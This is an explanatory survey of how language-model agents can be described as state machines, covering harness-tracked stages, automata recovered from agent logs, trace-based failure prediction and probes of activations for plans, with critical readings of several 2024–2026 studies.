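A language-model agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the ordinary software around it. The harness assembles a text, called the *context*, and sends it to the model. The model returns more text, which may contain a tool call such as a file search. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A long task can take hundreds of calls to the model.

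The agent can keep its state in four places:

| Location | Discrete? | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | yes, a sequence of tokens | the user, the model and the harness | the model, the harness and anyone with the log |
| Notes and memory files | yes, text or data | mostly the model, through tools | people and the harness at any time, the model once the text is in its context |
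| Variables in the harness, such as the current stage | yes, often with few values | the harness, sometimes at the model's request | the harness and its developers, the model if the harness tells it |
| Activations inside the model | only in the sense of finite precision | the model's own computation | the model's later layers and positions, people only with probes |

Activations are the only part of the agent's state that the model can recompute from its weights and context, apart from rounding differences. Unless the model uses latent reasoning, a harness can delete them between calls and lose only time. Two histories therefore leave an agent without latent reasoning in the same state if they lead to the same context, files, variables and conditions in the outside world. Because the model usually samples its tokens, this state determines only the probabilities of what comes next.

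There are far too many possible texts to list each one as a separate state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^51,689 possible texts of 11,000 tokens. A useful state machine for an agent has to ignore nearly everything in the text, so someone has to decide what to keep.

In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), the agent writes a simplified state into its own context. An extra call at the start splits the task into a fixed list of sub-goals. At every turn, the agent names the sub-goal it is working on, adds a sentence about its progress and chooses an action. The named sub-goal has only a few possible values, and a person can read it directly. But the model also sees the whole history, so two runs with the same active sub-goal can continue differently.

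### Stages fixed in advance

A harness can also store the stage in a variable instead of relying on the model to track it. *StateFlow* (2024) describes agents whose developers define the stages, transitions and prompts by hand, which requires a good understanding of the task. In *MetaAgent* (2025), software constructs the state machine. Each state has an agent that does the work, an instruction, a check on whether to move on, and a list of other agents that receive the result. A run succeeds if it reaches a final state and fails if it exceeds a maximum number of transitions.

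Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, use a state machine for engineering simulations, which calculate how a structure bends, heats up or vibrates. One agent clarifies the task with an engineer and another writes a plan. A third agent carries out the plan, going through the following loop for each step:

| State | What the agent does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | writes a script for the current step | verification |
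| Verification | runs the script on a temporary copy of the simulation and checks the result | after a pass, the harness saves the result and generation starts on the next step; after a failure, refinement |
| Refinement | reads the diagnosis and revises the script | verification |
| Ask human | puts a question to the engineer | the agent resumes with the answer |
| Exception | pauses after a failure of the agent itself | the interrupted state |

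Verification checks whether the simulation software accepts the script, then whether the result represents the intended physics. In one run, step 5 of the plan defined sets of points and edges on a curved shell. The agent went through generation once, verification four times and refinement three times before it could start the next step.

The language model leaves a state by naming the next one, and the harness checks that the state machine allows the move. The harness always has an exact record of the current state, but that state can still be wrong for the situation. If the model wrongly classifies a check as passed, the state machine makes a permitted move and saves a faulty result.

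Whenever the agent moves into generation, verification or refinement, the harness discards the conversation and builds a new context. The new context contains the current state, the plan for the current step, an inventory of the simulation so far and the location of the agent's files. The agent can open these files, which hold every earlier script, test result and diagnosis. In all 18 test runs, the new contexts started at about 11,000 tokens and stayed below 55,000, even in one run that took 1,144 calls.

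The name MarkovSim refers to the Markov property, which means that the future depends on the past only through the present state. Here that state has to include the files, because the agent may read any of them later. The design limits how much text the model sees at once, but it doesn't limit the agent's memory, because the files keep growing.

Sixteen of the 18 runs gave a result within 10% of the published value. In one of the failed runs, two steps used different units. The error became apparent only when the agent extracted the result, and the attempted repair damaged the simulation. The other failed run reported a stress with the wrong sign, which no check caught. The state machine worked as designed in both runs, but knowing the current stage did not prevent the agent from making errors within it.

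It is unknown how much the state machine contributed to the success rate, because Lei and colleagues did not test a version without it. They say that such comparisons are still needed. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had help from a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which played the engineer and made 27 corrections in 134 reviews.

A harness that discards text has to save the right information first. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested the effect of discarding history on Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and in 22.0% when the harness kept only the system prompt and the four latest messages. Keeping the agent's plan as well gave 20.7%, and adding reminders gave 24.7%. The agent evidently needed more from its history than the plan, perhaps what it had already seen and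 done. MarkovSim saves this kind of information in its files. However, the ALFWorld results have no error estimates, and none of the tested versions rebuilt the context from an organised memory.

A hand-written state machine can also organise memories of earlier tasks. In *From Experience to Strategy*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) converted past runs into paths through states such as "strategy planning" and "information analysis". They compared successful paths with failed ones, turned the differences into written advice, and learned which advice improved the results. This raised the average score on seven question-answering datasets from 0.334 to 0.365 for an eight-billion-parameter model and from 0.279 to 0.351 for a four-billion-parameter model. The models scored 0.352 and 0.325 with a baseline called "Direct Trajectory", which presumably showed them earlier runs without this processing.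 The states and the advice derived from them may therefore account for less than half of the improvement.

### Recovering a machine from an agent's logs

Most agents are not designed with explicit stages, but they produce logs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) builds state machines from these logs without access to the model. The method first replaces each message with a short label, called its *activity*. For a tool call, this is usually the tool's name. One run might become *user, search, edit, search, execute*.

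They then arrange all the runs in a prefix tree, as in extraction by merging. The tree for this run has a root and five nodes, two of which come directly after a *search*. Next, they merge all nodes that follow the same activity, so the two *search* nodes become one state, which creates a loop from *search* to *edit* and back. The result has five states: *start*, *user*, *search*, *edit* and *execute*. Finally, they remove transitions that occur only once in all the logs, unless a state has no other outgoing transition.

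Every node except the root follows exactly one activity, so the number of states is the number of activities plus one. Across twelve public datasets of coding, web browsing, customer service and other tasks, the machines had 7 to 43 states. These small numbers depend on how the researchers labelled the messages. For the same airline customer-service logs, the machine has 18 states if each tool has its own label, but six if the labels record only the sender and type of message.

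Merging by the last activity also discards what came before it. Suppose an agent runs the tests after every second edit, so its log is *edit, edit, test, edit, edit, test*. The merged machine has one *edit* state, from which the agent may edit again or test, so it also allows a test after a single edit, or ten edits in a row. To describe this agent correctly, the machine would need separate states for the first and second edits.

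The same problem occurs on real logs from the coding agent SWE-agent, where the machine's predictions left 1.07 bits of uncertainty about the next activity. A predictor that used both the machine's state and a longer stretch of the history reduced this to 0.69 bits. Two histories that end with the same activity can thus have different likely continuations, in which case the definition based on histories assigns them to different states. Cho and colleagues note that their machine describes the observed logs and does not identify the process that generated them.

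### Predicting failure

The machines can still be useful for monitoring. Cho and colleagues followed each run through the machine and recorded how often it visited each state, how long the messages were, how many errors occurred and how improbable the transitions were. A classifier used these features to predict whether the run had failed. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC ranged from 0.774 to 0.941 on the eight datasets of real runs with usable outcome labels.

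The machine itself seems to contribute less than these figures suggest. On SWE-agent, the full set of features scored 0.799, compared with 0.720 for simple statistics such as length and activity counts. When the comparison used richer sequence features and the same type of classifier for both, the full set scored 0.813 and the sequence features 0.793. Cho and colleagues also tested a simple alarm for runs still in progress. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, was 0.904 after an average of 32% of the run. But 84.3% of the SWE-agent runs failed, so an alarm that flagged every run would have scored 0.914.

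### One machine for four models

Cho and colleagues used three customer-service datasets in which GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had performed the same tasks with the same tools. For each dataset, they built one machine from the models' combined logs and measured its *replay fitness*, the share of steps in a log for which the machine has a transition. The fitness was 1.000 for every model.

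This perfect score is not very surprising, because the combined machine contains almost every transition that any of the four models made. A better test is to build a machine from one model's logs and measure its fitness on the other models' logs. These machines reached an average fitness of 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecommunications.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape these machines more than the language model does. This is plausible, because the harness determines many of the transitions. For example, a tool's output follows a tool call no matter which model made it. A direct test would change the harness while keeping the model and tasks the same.

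Replay fitness can miss differences between models because it measures whether a transition is possible, not how often it happens. A model that searches twice and one that searches twenty times can both score 1.000. Differences did appear in failure prediction, where a classifier had an average AUROC of 0.877 when trained and tested on the same model's runs, but 0.786 when tested on another model's runs.

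### Merging states by what happens next

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a merging rule closer to the standard definition of a state. The paper studies an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux computers, a common exercise in security testing. A language model reads the logs, proposes categories for the commands and responses, combines categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step.

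The Alergia algorithm then builds a prefix tree and merges two nodes if they have the same label and chance could explain the difference in how often each activity follows them. Given enough logs of the agent that tests after every second edit, Alergia would keep the first and second edits as separate nodes, because different activities follow them.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs on each of 12 computers, with at most 20 turns per run. In one of the resulting state machines, the agent exploited a privilege immediately after discovering it in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. Another state machine had 57 states. Keeping only the shortest paths to success reduced it to seven states and showed that the crucial step was reading a file of earlier commands. The probabilities in such a large machine are rough, since 20 runs of 20 turns provide at most 400 steps, or about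 seven per state.

The paper describes the states as latent states of the agent's decision-making. This goes beyond the evidence, because each label combines the agent's command with the computer's response. Two states may have different futures because the computer is in a different condition, even if the agent remembers nothing.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the machines to test whether tracking the state outside the model helps. They gave two small models different kinds of help, all derived from a much larger model's successful runs on the same computers. In the last version, the harness tracked the agent's progress through the learned machine and suggested one action at a time.

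| Help for the small model | Successes in 60 runs, 8B model | Successes in 60 runs, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 |
| the most common steps to success | 1 | 7 |
| a short written strategy | 5 | 7 |
| a detailed written guide | 5 | 13 |
| state tracked by the harness | 17 | 23 |

The written guides also drew on the successful runs, so the fairest comparison for state tracking is between the last two rows, where the difference is still large. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues observed that the small models lost track of where they were in multi-step instructions. But the tracked version also detected repeated actions and dead ends, which may explain part of the gain. Larger models may need such help less.

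### Agents with the same logs and different memories

A state machine built from an agent's logs may not match anything the agent remembers. Suppose two agents each have to update three files and then run the tests, and the harness shows them a list of unfinished files at every turn. Agent A ignores the list and counts its edits in private reasoning that the log omits. Agent B keeps no count and edits files until the list is empty. Both produce the log *edit, edit, edit, test*.

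Any method that uses only these logs infers the same machine for both agents. But A's counter has four values, from zero to three, while B stores no count. If someone undoes the second edit right after the agent makes it, A edits one more file and runs the tests with one file still out of date, whereas B edits two more files before running them. If nobody undoes an edit during recording, collecting more logs will not help distinguish the agents.

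The minimized machines of the Atari agents had a similar problem, since they could replace memory with observation without changing how the agents played. With a language-model agent, we can often intervene from outside the model by editing a note, a harness variable or the context and watching what changes. To find out whether the model represents the current step internally, we need access to its activations.

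### Looking for plans and stages in the activations

Several studies from 2026 have probed activations for plans or progress. A high probe score can be misleading, as *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) shows for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. A probe predicted task progress with R² = 0.95. The researchers changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" but kept the images the same. The robot was now making progress on the wrong task, yet the probe's output barely changed, so it was probably based on the images alone. A probe trained with swapped instructions did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33.

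*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, while it navigated a grid. A two-layer probe used the activations after the model had finished reasoning to predict the next move with 66.49% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Probes could also predict short sequences of moves better than chance. The activations after reasoning gave better predictions than those before it for sequences of up to four moves, but worse predictions for longer ones. This suggests that the activations contain a rough plan as well as the next move.

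Mehta and Datta measured how much an earlier plan still affects the model's activations. They asked an agent in ALFWorld to write a plan and then continue with the task. They then replayed the same actions and observations with the planning exchange removed, and compared the two runs' activations just before each action. The cosine distance between them was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

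The fall does not mean that the model forgot the plan, because the agent's later messages often restate parts of it and appear in both versions. The versions also differ in length, which can change the activations. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it acts, the difference grew over time to about 0.13.

Mehta and Datta also trained a probe to predict this difference from the activations. It reached R² = 0.847 on new tasks, compared with 0.575 for a prediction based only on the number of steps since the plan. The activations therefore contain information about the plan's effect beyond the number of steps elapsed, but this probe does not identify the current step of the plan.

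In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that a model encodes its next step. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model, lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads whose outputs indicate which task the model will do next. To interpret these outputs, the researchers added them to the activations in a separate run of the same model and asked it to describe the operation. The descriptions matched the upcoming code about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line, and over 90% three tokens before the task's code began. Another language model judged the matches and counted partial ones.

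When Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in C++ up to 96% of the time. The encoding can therefore affect what the model does, and it represents the task separately from the words of the code. It remained recognisable while the model wrote the code, although it gradually weakened.

Because of the transformer's limited depth, Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly works out its current task by comparing the instructions with the code written so far, rather than carrying this encoding forward. In support of this, when they changed what the heads read from the instructions partway through a task, the model switched to a different task. On this account, the text stores the state and the activations hold a temporary reading of it. The Sokoban agents, by contrast, carry their plans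 forward in a recurrent memory.

The model can find its next task without the 122 heads. Its performance held up when they were cut off from the description of that task, and fell sharply only when the researchers cut off a larger set of 250. The model could also still do most tasks when the 122 were the only heads in the upper layers with access to the description. The experiments supplied the correct code up to the start of each task, whereas in a full agent run the model would have to infer its progress from its own mistakes, tool results and revised plans.
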